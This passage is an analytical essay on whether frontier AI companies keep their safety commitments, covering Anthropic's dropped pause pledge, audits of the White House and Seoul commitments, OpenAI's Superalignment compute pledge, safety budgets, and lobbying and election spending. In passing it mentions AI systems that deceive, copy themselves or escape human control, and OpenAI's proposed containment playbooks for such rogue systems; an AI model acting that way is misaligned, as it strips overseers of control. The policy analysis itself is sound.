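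SaferAI is cautious about what these revisions mean, because a company might improve its internal procedures while simplifying its public document, or discover that an early promise made little sense. Neither company published a clear justification for its changes, so outsiders can't tell whether it had learned something or wanted fewer obligations. Anthropic did explain at length why it had dropped its pause pledge.

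Meta's framework from early 2025 has an unusually clear promise to stop development if safeguards fail. But the promise applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" one of the disasters Meta lists, such as an automated attack on a well-protected corporate network. If a rival has already released a model that can do the same thing, the promise doesn't cover Meta's model, even if it is just as dangerous. Meta has since published a fuller framework.

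Suppose a careless developer releases a model that can guide a novice through making a known biological weapon, and the four largest American developers have equally capable models. The clause in Meta's 2025 framework would let it continue developing its model. Google DeepMind could argue that its model adds little risk to what already exists, and OpenAI could consider adjusting its requirements. Anthropic could also continue, but its new policy commits it to keeping its existing protections against known biological weapons whatever its competitors do. Although the new policy is weaker overall, it sets a firmer minimum in this case than version 2.2, which let Anthropic lower even those protections.

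### The companies' defense

Anthropic's main defense for not keeping its pause pledge is the participation argument that pausing alone would give less careful competitors the lead.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that SaferAI's study cites, similarly notes that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

Karnofsky (2026), who led the development of the new version, defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, speaking for himself. He says Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily think the company had bound itself more tightly. The warning in the 2023 version appears to have been much narrower than he suggests, since Williams and Freund found that its exception covered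 only extreme emergencies.

Another defense is that the early pledges went beyond what anyone knew how to do. In 2024, Anthropic wrote that the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large a safety margin a model needed before it reached a threshold. By 2026 it had concluded that fixed lists of controls for future models were "overly rigid". Williams and Freund report Karnofsky's claim that the strongest level of security on RAND's scale isn't currently possible. If so, a company that had promised to reach that level before continuing would have had to stop.

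The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to conclude that a model was still below a threshold, because declaring that it had reached one could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause. An employee who wanted to avoid a pause could interpret every ambiguous test result as evidence that the model was below the threshold. Under the new policy, admitting that a model is dangerous has milder consequences for the company, which should make such admissions more likely.

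### What the critics say

Critics reply that a pause pledge matters most when pausing would set the company back, which happens mainly because of competition. A company with no close rivals can stop for a few months and lose little. If the pledge lapses as soon as a competitor might catch up, it mostly covers cases in which the company might have paused anyway.

Promises that refer to competitors can also weaken one another. According to SaferAI's study, when one company lowers its standards, it also lowers the baseline for the others. Standards can therefore fall gradually across companies without any of them breaking a promise.

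Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic had paused work because its own model was too dangerous, governments might have taken the danger more seriously and acted to restrain the whole industry. They don't expect the same reaction to a risk report in which Anthropic calls the danger unacceptably high but justifies going ahead. Their point also weakens Anthropic's argument about competition, because a pause that led to regulation could slow its competitors too. Nobody knows how likely that is, and a pause would hurt Anthropic whether or not regulation followed.

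They add that Anthropic's own reasoning obliges it to push harder for regulation. In early 2026, they judged that its efforts fell short of that obligation, though they acknowledged that the political climate made progress difficult.

Companies have options between an unlimited pause and no firm promise, though both sides sometimes treat these as the only two choices. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could promise minimum staffing for its safety goals, or require the board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. A company could also promise a pause of fixed length, long enough for outsiders to examine a dangerous model but short enough that the company wouldn't lose the race. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks in August 2026, so a short pause doesn't seem impossible for a leading company.

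### Whether an honest weaker pledge narrows the gap

Williams and Freund initially disliked version 3.0 but came to see it more favorably. They thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause under the old policy anyway. They preferred an openly weaker promise to one Anthropic wouldn't keep, or to an exception it would have to justify with doubtful claims about small added risks.

Whether lowering a promise changes the gap depends on which gap one measures. Northmoor, the invented company from earlier, needed ten precautions, promised eight and took five. If it lowers its promise to five, its compliance gap falls from three to zero, but its commitment gap grows from two to five. Its total gap is still five because it takes the same precautions as before, so nobody is safer, although the public has a more accurate picture of the company.

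The total gap changes only if the new promise affects what Northmoor does. Suppose Northmoor took the fifth precaution only to avoid the embarrassment of falling further short of its promise. Under the weaker promise, it might take only four, and the total gap would grow to six. But if the old promise had discouraged it from reporting dangerous test results, the weaker one might lead it to discover a problem and take a sixth precaution, and the gap would shrink to four.

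Some evidence suggests that strong promises changed Anthropic's behavior. Karnofsky emphasizes how much effort the company put into developing its current safeguards under the old policy, and Anthropic counts it as a success that the policy forced such work. This supports keeping demanding promises, at least where the company can realistically meet them. Anthropic hopes its roadmap will have the same effect, but missing a public goal is less embarrassing than breaking a promise.

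Version 3.0 had no immediate effect on Anthropic's total gap, since the company kept its existing safeguards. It widened the commitment gap and made that gap much easier to see. The larger danger is that the company may now omit safeguards as its models improve, especially protection against theft by states, which it recommends to everyone but no longer commits to providing.

The effect on other companies could matter more than the effect on Anthropic. Many modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's policy, and Williams and Freund worry that some will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything like the risk reports.

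## Whether companies kept their voluntary commitments

Weaker promises are easier to keep, so measuring compliance requires comparing a company's conduct with what it had promised at the time. Most of the evidence concerns two sets of promises that many companies made jointly, one to the White House in 2023 and one at the Seoul summit in 2024. Journalists and watchdog groups have also examined individual companies' promises.

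### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for public evidence that the 16 companies had done what they promised.

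Much of the commitments' text was too vague to score directly. For example, the companies promised to work on "protecting children" without saying how. The researchers therefore split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage from the original text, and wrote criteria for awarding each point. They scored 16 companies on every indicator, using only material that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

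The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). Apple scored lowest, with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test models for dangers, with help from outside experts | 3 | 35% |
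| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | 4 | 53% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 23% |
| Reward outsiders for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and safety tests | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

Two researchers separately scored every indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements. The two disagreed on 117 of the 480 judgments, about a quarter, whereas random guessing would have produced disagreement on about half. Only one point separates each of the top four companies from the next, so their order means little. The gap between them and Apple is much too large for a few debatable judgments to explain.

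### Protecting model weights

The commitment with the lowest score is also among the most relevant to catastrophic risk. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Wang and colleagues turned this commitment into three indicators:

- The company stores and works with the weights in a secure environment.
- It has a program for detecting insider threats, such as an employee who plans to steal a model.
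- It limits access to the weights to staff who need it for their jobs.

The researchers gave points only for evidence of controls on the models themselves, not for ordinary cybersecurity. OpenAI earned two of the three points, for a secure research environment and a system that manages access to its weights. Anthropic also earned two, for its security controls and its insider risk program. It missed the third because its policy described tools for managing access but didn't specifically mention weights. Microsoft earned two, and Amazon and Google earned one each.

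The study reports an average score of 17 percent for this commitment in its summary and 23 percent in its detailed results. The difference comes from Palantir, a data analysis company that doesn't appear to develop frontier models. Palantir gets all three points by default in the detailed results, but zero in the summary average. At least ten companies scored zero in either case.

A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence, so the company may still have kept its promise. Cohere, for example, said that only authorized employees could use its cloud infrastructure, but it didn't say whether this covered its model weights. IBM sold services for protecting AI models but didn't clearly say that it used them on its own models. For OpenAI's zero on insider threats, the study cites a 2024 article titled "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees", which suggests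 the company was at least building an insider-threat program.

The companies had promised to protect their weights but had not promised to tell the public how, and a detailed description could help a thief. Some of the zeros may not reflect broken promises, because the commitment covers only "proprietary and unreleased" weights, and Meta, IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI had let anyone download the flagship models the researchers examined.

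Missing evidence counts more against a company on the public reporting commitment, because the company had promised to publish. Only five of the 16 companies got the point for reporting tests for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons. The other 11 hadn't published such results, though some had published tests for lesser problems, such as toxic language.

A point doesn't prove that a company kept its promise either, since nobody inspected its systems. Every company earned a point for information sharing by joining a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organizations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

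### What the scores say about catastrophic risk

The overall scores combine precautions against catastrophe with promises about education, privacy and medical research. The first three commitments in the table, on testing, information sharing and model weights, are closer to the leaders' warnings. OpenAI and Anthropic each earned nine of the ten points for the indicators under these commitments, Google and Microsoft six, and Amazon and Meta five. All 16 companies averaged 39 percent on these indicators, well below their overall average.

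Only OpenAI and Anthropic documented testing for every danger named in the commitments, including weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. They were also the only two with a lasting arrangement for sharing nonpublic information with the government. Both had agreed to give the AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release.

The highest average, 92 percent for marking AI-generated content, is inflated by the scoring. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) relied on this average when it reported that companies had shown the most commitment to such measures. Half of the companies didn't make models that generate audio or images, and they received all four points by default. The other half averaged about 84 percent, which is still higher than the average for any other commitment. Default points matter more for individual companies. Palantir's score of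 47 percent would fall to 30 percent without the seven indicators that didn't apply to it.

At the other extreme, no company got the point for helping the public understand AI. The criteria required a lasting program covering AI's nature, capabilities, limitations and impact. Microsoft had made a video series with the comedian Trevor Noah, but the researchers considered it a one-off. The result may reflect the strictness of the criteria more than the companies' efforts.

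Even a high score doesn't show that the White House commitments changed what a company did. All 16 companies, for example, reported what their models could do, which they would probably have done anyway to attract customers. The first seven signers averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect the commitments fit the first group's existing business practices better.

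### The Seoul commitments

The promises that 16 companies made in Seoul in May 2024 were more specific. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company had to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on February 10, 2025. The company had to state in it what level of severe risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models' risks below that level. "In the extreme", it would not develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't. The companies also promised to follow their frameworks and devote sufficient resources to them.

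Whether a company published a framework is easy to check. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the companies that had published one by late 2025 and those that hadn't. Combined with the timing of the documents, it gives this picture of the 16 original signers:

| Outcome | Companies |
| --- | --- |
| Published a framework by the deadline | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
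| Published a draft by the deadline and a final version in August 2025 | xAI |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| Had published no framework by late 2025 | Inflection AI, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu (now Z.ai) |

The share of companies that kept the promise is 56 percent if publishing a final framework on time is enough, but 38 percent if every part of the promise counts. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that campaigns for responsible AI development, graded the companies soon after the deadline and found that ten of the 16 had not publicly fulfilled every part. Meta was among them even though it had published a framework. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations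 agency for digital technologies, described the same results as six companies complying fully, four partly, and six falling short.

Four more companies signed later, and the British government was still adding names to its list three days before the Paris summit. By November 2025, eight of the 20 signers had failed to publish a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight were all three Chinese signers and five companies from elsewhere. One of the Chinese companies, Z.ai, still had not published one in July 2026.

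The deadline seems to have influenced some companies. More than half of the 12 frameworks that existed by late 2025 were published that year, several of them in the week before the Paris summit. Unlike most of the White House promises, the promise to publish a framework had a deadline, and anyone would notice if a company didn't produce one.

It is much harder to tell whether the companies followed their frameworks after publishing them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* attributes this to vague wording, because a company that promises to act "as appropriate" can rarely be shown to have broken that promise. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) also found that outsiders often can't tell whether companies follow their frameworks.

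The promise to halt "in the extreme" is the hardest to reconcile with later events, because it makes no exception for cases where competitors are careless. By July 2026, according to Axios, reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* thought Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

Weakening a safety commitment doesn't automatically put a company in breach, because the Seoul text allows its approach to "evolve" if the company publicly explains the change and its reasons. Anthropic gave its reasons when it dropped its pause pledge. xAI and Google DeepMind didn't clearly justify weakening their promises in 2025, which was itself a departure from what they had agreed in Seoul.

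### OpenAI's computing pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI far more capable than humans. It pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this work over four years. Compute means computing power, mostly the specialized chips that researchers need to train and test models.

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Kahn (2024) interviewed about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. They all said the team had never received anything close to the promised amount. It got a much smaller share in the company's quarterly budgets, and executives routinely rejected its requests for more. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

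The wording makes it hard to say how much computing power OpenAI had promised. If it had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023, it might have meant to give the team 20,000 of them in each of the four years, or only 5,000. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team which interpretation was right. The team could also have received 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

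Tech Brew, summarizing a later investigation by *The New Yorker*, reports that the team actually received about 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware. That would clearly breach a commitment to provide 20 percent every year. It would technically be consistent with providing most of the computing power in the fourth year, but the team no longer existed by then.

OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions, but Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly to Leike, thanking him and saying that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work". They emphasized testing the models OpenAI was developing over theoretical work on future ones. In a letter to US senators later in 2024, OpenAI described the pledge as covering AI safety in general and denied having promised the computing power to the Superalignment team.

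OpenAI's interpretation is hard to reconcile with its announcement, which introduced the team and the pledge together. But if the company is right, safety work elsewhere in the company would count toward the pledge, so the team's treatment doesn't show whether OpenAI kept it. The four years also don't end until July 2027. Even full compliance could amount to a small share of OpenAI's later computing power, because the pledge covered only what the company had secured by mid-2023. If its total grew tenfold, the pledged 20 percent would be 2 percent of the new total.

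There is strong evidence that the OpenAI team didn't get the resources it expected. Several people said so independently, and one of the team's leaders said publicly that it had run short. The evidence that OpenAI spent less than it promised on safety as a whole is weak, and only the company's own records could show whether it did.

### Late and missing documents

xAI's missed deadline is a simpler case. After publishing its draft framework in February 2025, the company set itself a deadline of May 10 for the final version. It missed that date, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported on the basis of the Midas Project's findings. xAI (2025) dates the final framework August 20, which made it 102 days late.

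Before publishing its final framework, xAI released Grok 4, and Fortune (2025) reported that it did so without a safety report. In the framework, xAI wrote that it "seriously considers safety and security". It also described the thresholds and procedures as ones it "may utilize", so it could leave them unused without breaking its commitment.

The most recent allegation came in September 2026, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to publish promised risk assessments for its Astra models, including on the danger of losing control of them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). California requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so a missing assessment could break the law as well as OpenAI's commitment.

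This is still an allegation by a campaigning group. OpenAI could refute it by pointing to the assessments, or argue that its framework didn't require it to publish them for these models. Outsiders can check a promise to publish without the company's internal records, which they would need to check the computing pledge.

### Promises that companies kept

Companies have kept some promises that took substantial work. Google built SynthID, a system for marking and identifying AI-generated content. Amazon put watermarks in the images and videos made by its Nova models and released a tool for detecting the watermarks. OpenAI and Anthropic began paying outsiders to find flaws in their models, and Anthropic added a program aimed at universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on many subjects.

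Anthropic also published a page that lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done about each. Wang and colleagues recommend that other companies do the same, though they caution that the page doesn't show whether Anthropic did enough. They disagreed with some companies' self-assessments. Meta, for instance, said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing information that wasn't already public.

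Few of these successes received as much attention as the dispute over OpenAI's computing power, so a list of broken promises is a poor guide to the share of promises that companies break. A company that kept 36 of 40 promises and one that kept one of five would look equally unreliable on such a list, with four broken promises each, although the first kept 90 percent of its promises and the second 20 percent.

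*Artificial Guarantees*, a collection by ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, includes many entries about Amodei and Altman that aren't broken promises. Several contrast Altman's "lights out" warning with calmer remarks he made later, which shows a change in stated belief. Others contrast an executive's concern about AI with the company's lobbying. One entry resembles a broken promise. It contrasts an alleged assurance that Anthropic would not advance the state of the art with the company's claim that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "raises the industry bar for intelligence". But the entry doesn't include Anthropic's reply, so readers can't tell whether the company accepts that it made such a promise.

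### Audits and single cases

A systematic audit avoids this bias because researchers choose the promises before they know the results. They can also use the same list to compare companies. But each promise gets very little attention, and a precaution that takes years of work counts the same as joining a consortium.

OpenAI's record in 2024 shows how much an audit can miss. Kahn published his account of the computing pledge that May, well before Wang and colleagues' cutoff, but their audit didn't cover it because they excluded press reports and the pledge wasn't one of the White House commitments. They gave OpenAI the point for advancing safety research because it had developed its Preparedness Framework, and they ranked the company first. Kahn's account and the ranking can both be correct, since a company can document that it kept most of the promises it shares with other companies and still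 deny a safety team the resources it expected.

An earlier investigation, by the journalist Melissa Heikkilä in 2024, partly supports the audit's results. She asked the first seven companies to sign the White House commitments what they had done to keep them, and six replied. She also included comments from outside researchers. Like the audit, she found more progress on watermarking than on encouraging outsiders to report flaws. But she also found progress on testing, where the audit's average was only 35 percent. Her evidence, like the audit's, came largely from the companies, so both may be too generous even where they agree.

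A better audit would combine a fixed list of promises with access to internal records. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving outside auditors "deep, secure access to non-public information". With that access, auditors could check the computing pledge by comparing OpenAI's quarterly allocations with the amount it had secured by July 2023. They could also see who has access to model weights without publishing details that would help a thief.

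By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission outside reviews of whether they follow their safety frameworks. A company's board could learn far more from such a review than from the public record, but outsiders would learn only what the company allowed the reviewers to publish. Even the most thorough reviewer couldn't have determined how many chips the "20%" commitment required.

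## Spending, staffing and lobbying as evidence of priorities

Every AI company has to decide how to divide its computing power, staff and political influence, even if it has promised nothing about safety. These decisions are evidence about the total gap between leaders' beliefs and their companies' practices, because a leader who takes catastrophe seriously would presumably spend heavily on preventing it. Budgets are mostly secret, but lobbying and political donations are partly public.

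### The share that goes to safety

OpenAI pledged 20 percent of its computing power to its Superalignment team, but the team reportedly received 1 to 2 percent. The lower figure covers only that team, and it became public because people who knew the budget talked to journalists.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers track how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee AI agents, and how they allocate computing power. Anthropic measured its own allocation of computing power between July 13 and July 20, 2026, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The company warned that safety research usually needs far less computing power than training a frontier model does, so the share of computing power spent on safety doesn't capture its whole safety effort.

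One week may also not represent the whole year, since a large training run starting a few days later would change every share. Anthropic calculated the figures itself, though it plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company and monitor such figures.

Staff time is just as hard to measure. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts of its AI agents' work each week for a closer look, and about 50 of them reach a human reviewer. The low number could reflect efficient filtering or too few reviewers, depending on how many serious cases are among the transcripts that no human reads.

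The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. The company didn't answer the institute's survey, which asked about safety teams, so it may employ safety staff the institute couldn't find. The institute also counted safety publications and found far more from Anthropic than from OpenAI, but that count measures output, not spending.

### What counts as safety work

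Suppose Northmoor, the invented company, has 1,000 chips. It uses 500 to serve customers and 500 for research. Of the research chips, 10 study how to detect deception by AI systems, 15 test new models for dangerous abilities, and 50 train models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A critic could count only the first group, divide by all 1,000 chips and correctly report that Northmoor uses 1 percent of its chips for safety. Northmoor could count all three groups, divide by the 500 research chips and just as correctly report that it uses 15 percent of its research chips for safety.

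The 50 training chips are the most debatable item to count as safety spending. A model that reliably does what people ask is safer, but it is also easier to sell, so Northmoor would probably do much of this work even if nobody there feared a catastrophe. Counting the chips shows how much Northmoor spends on making models do what people ask, but overstates how much fear of catastrophe has changed its budget.

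The overlap between safety and capabilities work would also complicate any rule that set a minimum share for safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, found that fixing the share before anyone knows which safety methods work does little harm, unless safety work also advances capabilities. In that case, the money meant to reduce the danger also brings it closer. The AI Futures Project, whose proposal Gan discusses, wants a minimum share for *transparent* safety research, which would at least let outsiders see what a company was counting as safety.

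A small share of spending can still be a large sum. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and 1 percent of that would be $8 billion. But without a common definition of safety spending, readers can't rank the companies by either share or sum. Most safety budgets are also secret, so this part of the gap remains unmeasured, and a missing figure doesn't mean a company spends nothing.

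It is also uncertain how much a bigger share for safety would help. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modeled a laboratory that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed to 14 percent, and a 75 percent chance to 51 percent. These results depend on how productive the model assumes safety research to be, so they aren't forecasts.

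The timing result matters more for the participation argument. In Gan's model, safety research doesn't delay any new capability if it uses computing power that would otherwise serve customers. A company that stays in the race to make it safer could therefore serve fewer customers, do more safety research and still keep up with its rivals. But the model treats the laboratory's stock of computing power as already committed, whereas a real company with fewer customers would have less money for its next chips.

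### Positions on AI laws

Companies' positions on legislation are easier to establish. The table summarizes those the Future of Life Institute recorded in 2026. SB 1047 was a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The last column covers federal preemption, meaning a national law that stops states from enforcing their own AI laws.

| Company | EU AI Act | SB 1047 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 53 (California) | SB 315 (Illinois) | Preemption |
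| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | None listed | Sought changes, then gave cautious support | None listed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Opposed in 2025 |
| OpenAI | Lobbied to weaken parts | Opposed | None listed | None listed | Endorsed | Supported |
| Google DeepMind | Opposed "high-risk" label for general-purpose models | Opposed | Opposition from industry groups with ties to Google | Opposition from a trade group | Opposition from a trade group | Warned against state rules |
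| Meta | Lobbied to limit safety rules | Opposed | Opposed through affiliated groups | None listed | Opposition from a trade group | Supported |
| xAI | None listed | Musk supported it | None listed | None listed | None listed | None listed |

Mistral's Arthur Mensch has called the EU AI Act far from ideal but workable. DeepSeek and Alibaba have had a different kind of influence, by helping draft Chinese technical standards. The standard DeepSeek worked on covers the safety of training data and models but doesn't mention frontier risks.

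The Illinois entries for Google and Meta come from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that both companies belong to. This evidence is indirect, but either company could have disagreed with the group publicly, and the institute recorded no such statement from either.

OpenAI told European officials in 2023 that general models such as GPT-4 shouldn't face strict obligations unless someone adapted them for specific uses, and Google DeepMind wanted the European rules to target applications. These positions fit poorly with what the companies' leaders have said about extreme risks. If a model can help someone build a biological weapon or can escape human control, the danger comes from its abilities, whatever product it is part of.

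The EU later offered developers a voluntary code of practice for showing that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and Meta refused. OpenAI and Google had lobbied against parts of the act, but they accepted detailed rules once it had passed.

The table summarizes these positions but does not replace the companies' own documents. The Future of Life Institute relied on press reports for some entries, including OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047. It also treated the preference for federal rules that Anthropic stated when endorsing SB 53 as a departure from the company's support for state laws. Anthropic explains its position more clearly in its June 2026 policy framework, which says Congress should override state laws only with a federal regime at least as strong as the strictest measures Anthropic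 proposes, and only on the specific subjects that regime covers. Otherwise, "states should retain full authority to legislate".

### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their executives also took sides in the 2026 congressional elections, mainly through super PACs, which are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give to candidates' campaigns.

The super PAC Leading the Future began in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). It opposes what it calls burdensome regulation, including requirements for safety tests before release. It says it supports candidates who want a national framework for AI, which NOTUS, a political news site, calls an industry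 euphemism for blocking state laws. OpenAI says it doesn't directly fund any super PAC, but its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, helped found Leading the Future.

Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports AI safeguards and has ties to three super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). WYSU (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the nonprofit "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards".

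The sums below come from Citation Needed, journalist Molly White's project on political spending, and from *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, a website that tracks federal filings. They don't all have the same end date.

| Network | Main known corporate or executive donors | Spent on races | Other money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman | $37.6 million | $80.8 million raised in total |
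| Public First | Anthropic | $24.7 million | $51.2 million still available |
| Meta's committees | Meta | $1.9 million | $65 million in two dormant committees |

Neither of the two main networks is fully open about its donors. Public First Action received another $30 million from donors it hasn't named. Leading the Future has a similar nonprofit arm, and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that it moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules, and Leading the Future didn't respond to a request for comment, according to a summary of that investigation in *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

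The most expensive contest showed a disagreement that the companies' official positions did not. The Future of Life Institute lists no stance on New York's RAISE Act for either OpenAI or Anthropic. But when the act's author, the state legislator Alex Bores, ran for Congress, the two networks spent $21.3 million on his race, 42 percent of their total spending in the primaries. Leading the Future opposed Bores, Public First supported him, and he lost.

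Other races are weaker evidence of what the donors wanted. Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting a Republican who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, which is hard to reconcile with the group's original aims. The group also mostly backed likely winners, which may earn goodwill but reveals little about the policies donors wanted. Of its 28 candidates, 25 had won their primaries by the time of an article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office republished. Sledge found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

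By June, groups that favored safety rules had spent nearly $28 million, more than the $22 million spent by groups that favored lighter rules, according to a count in Fortune (2026). *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs had backed lost in November.

All these sums are small for the companies involved. Anthropic's $20 million is about 0.015% of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says it had on hand in October. The donation shows that Anthropic supports regulation, but it is poor evidence of how much the company would sacrifice for it. News emerged around the start of October that Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI's staff objected.

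### A test for sincere opposition

Companies that oppose a safety bill often say they want regulation but think the bill is badly designed. OpenAI told Newsom in 2025 that "a patchwork of state rules" could slow innovation without making anyone safer. A trade group that represents Google objected that SB 53 might force companies to expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. Such objections can be sincere, because even a leader who fears a catastrophe has reason to oppose a law that takes safety staff away from useful work or helps attackers.

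But a company that wants no rules can make the same objections. One way to tell the difference is to check whether the company proposed a workable alternative and backed it when a legislature offered it. A workable alternative specifies who must do what, and what happens if they don't. Backing it is stronger evidence than proposing it, because a company risks little by asking for a federal law that Congress is unlikely to pass.

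### Anthropic

Anthropic passes the first part of this test. Its June policy framework (Anthropic, 2026) would apply to developers that use more than 10^25 calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test for biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. They would also have to publish a risk report every six months, tell the government about critical safety incidents within 15 days and give an independent evaluator access to their most capable models. A government agency could seek penalties that scale with a company's worldwide revenue.

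The framework is less definite about stopping dangerous models. Anthropic writes that there should ultimately be a way to block or deter their release, but it lists options instead of recommending one. Under the strictest option, an agency could ban a developer from releasing further models until the developer corrected a violation. A weaker option would require the agency to win a lawsuit first.

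Many of the duties in Anthropic's framework resemble the company's existing practices, including its regular risk reports, so the law might burden its rivals more. Mensch has accused some large companies of exaggerating existential risk to get regulations that lock out smaller competitors. Anthropic's framework would be poorly suited to that purpose because its revenue and spending thresholds exempt small developers.

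Anthropic's record on bills is mostly favorable. It raised concerns about SB 1047 and helped shape the final version, and Amodei then acknowledged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. That support was lukewarm, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill. Anthropic later endorsed SB 53 and SB 315. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* goes further than the state transparency laws the company had supported, arguing that transparency alone is no longer enough.

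ControlAI accuses Anthropic of lobbying against the kind of testing and auditing that Anthropic said governments should require, and of wanting fines only after a catastrophe. If the second charge is accurate, Anthropic has since changed its position, because its framework would penalize developers for failing to run required tests even if nobody was hurt.

Anthropic's conduct in Washington is harder to defend. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (October 2026) judged the company's leaked draft of a federal bill stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would override. If he is right, the draft did not meet the condition for preemption that Anthropic had set in June. The draft may not be the company's final position, but it is better evidence of what Anthropic would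 accept in a negotiation than a published list of principles.

### OpenAI

In 2023, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, called for federal licenses and outside audits. A year later, California's SB 1047 proposed requiring outside evaluations and incident reporting. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that such requirements would hinder innovation and put American companies at a disadvantage. The company could reply that Altman had asked for federal rules, not state ones. But that defense became much weaker in 2025, when Altman opposed requiring government approval, which had been central to his 2023 proposal.

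The same year, OpenAI supported federal preemption of state AI laws. NOTUS reports that attempts to limit such laws failed twice in Congress in 2025. If one had passed without a strong federal law to replace the state laws, developers would have faced fewer rules, even if OpenAI sincerely wanted a national standard.

OpenAI's 2026 proposals are more ambitious in some respects. The company's plan for an "industrial policy" includes government-coordinated "containment playbooks" for rogue AI systems that copy themselves and can't easily be recalled. The playbooks would help prepare for an emergency but don't specify what a developer must do to prevent one.

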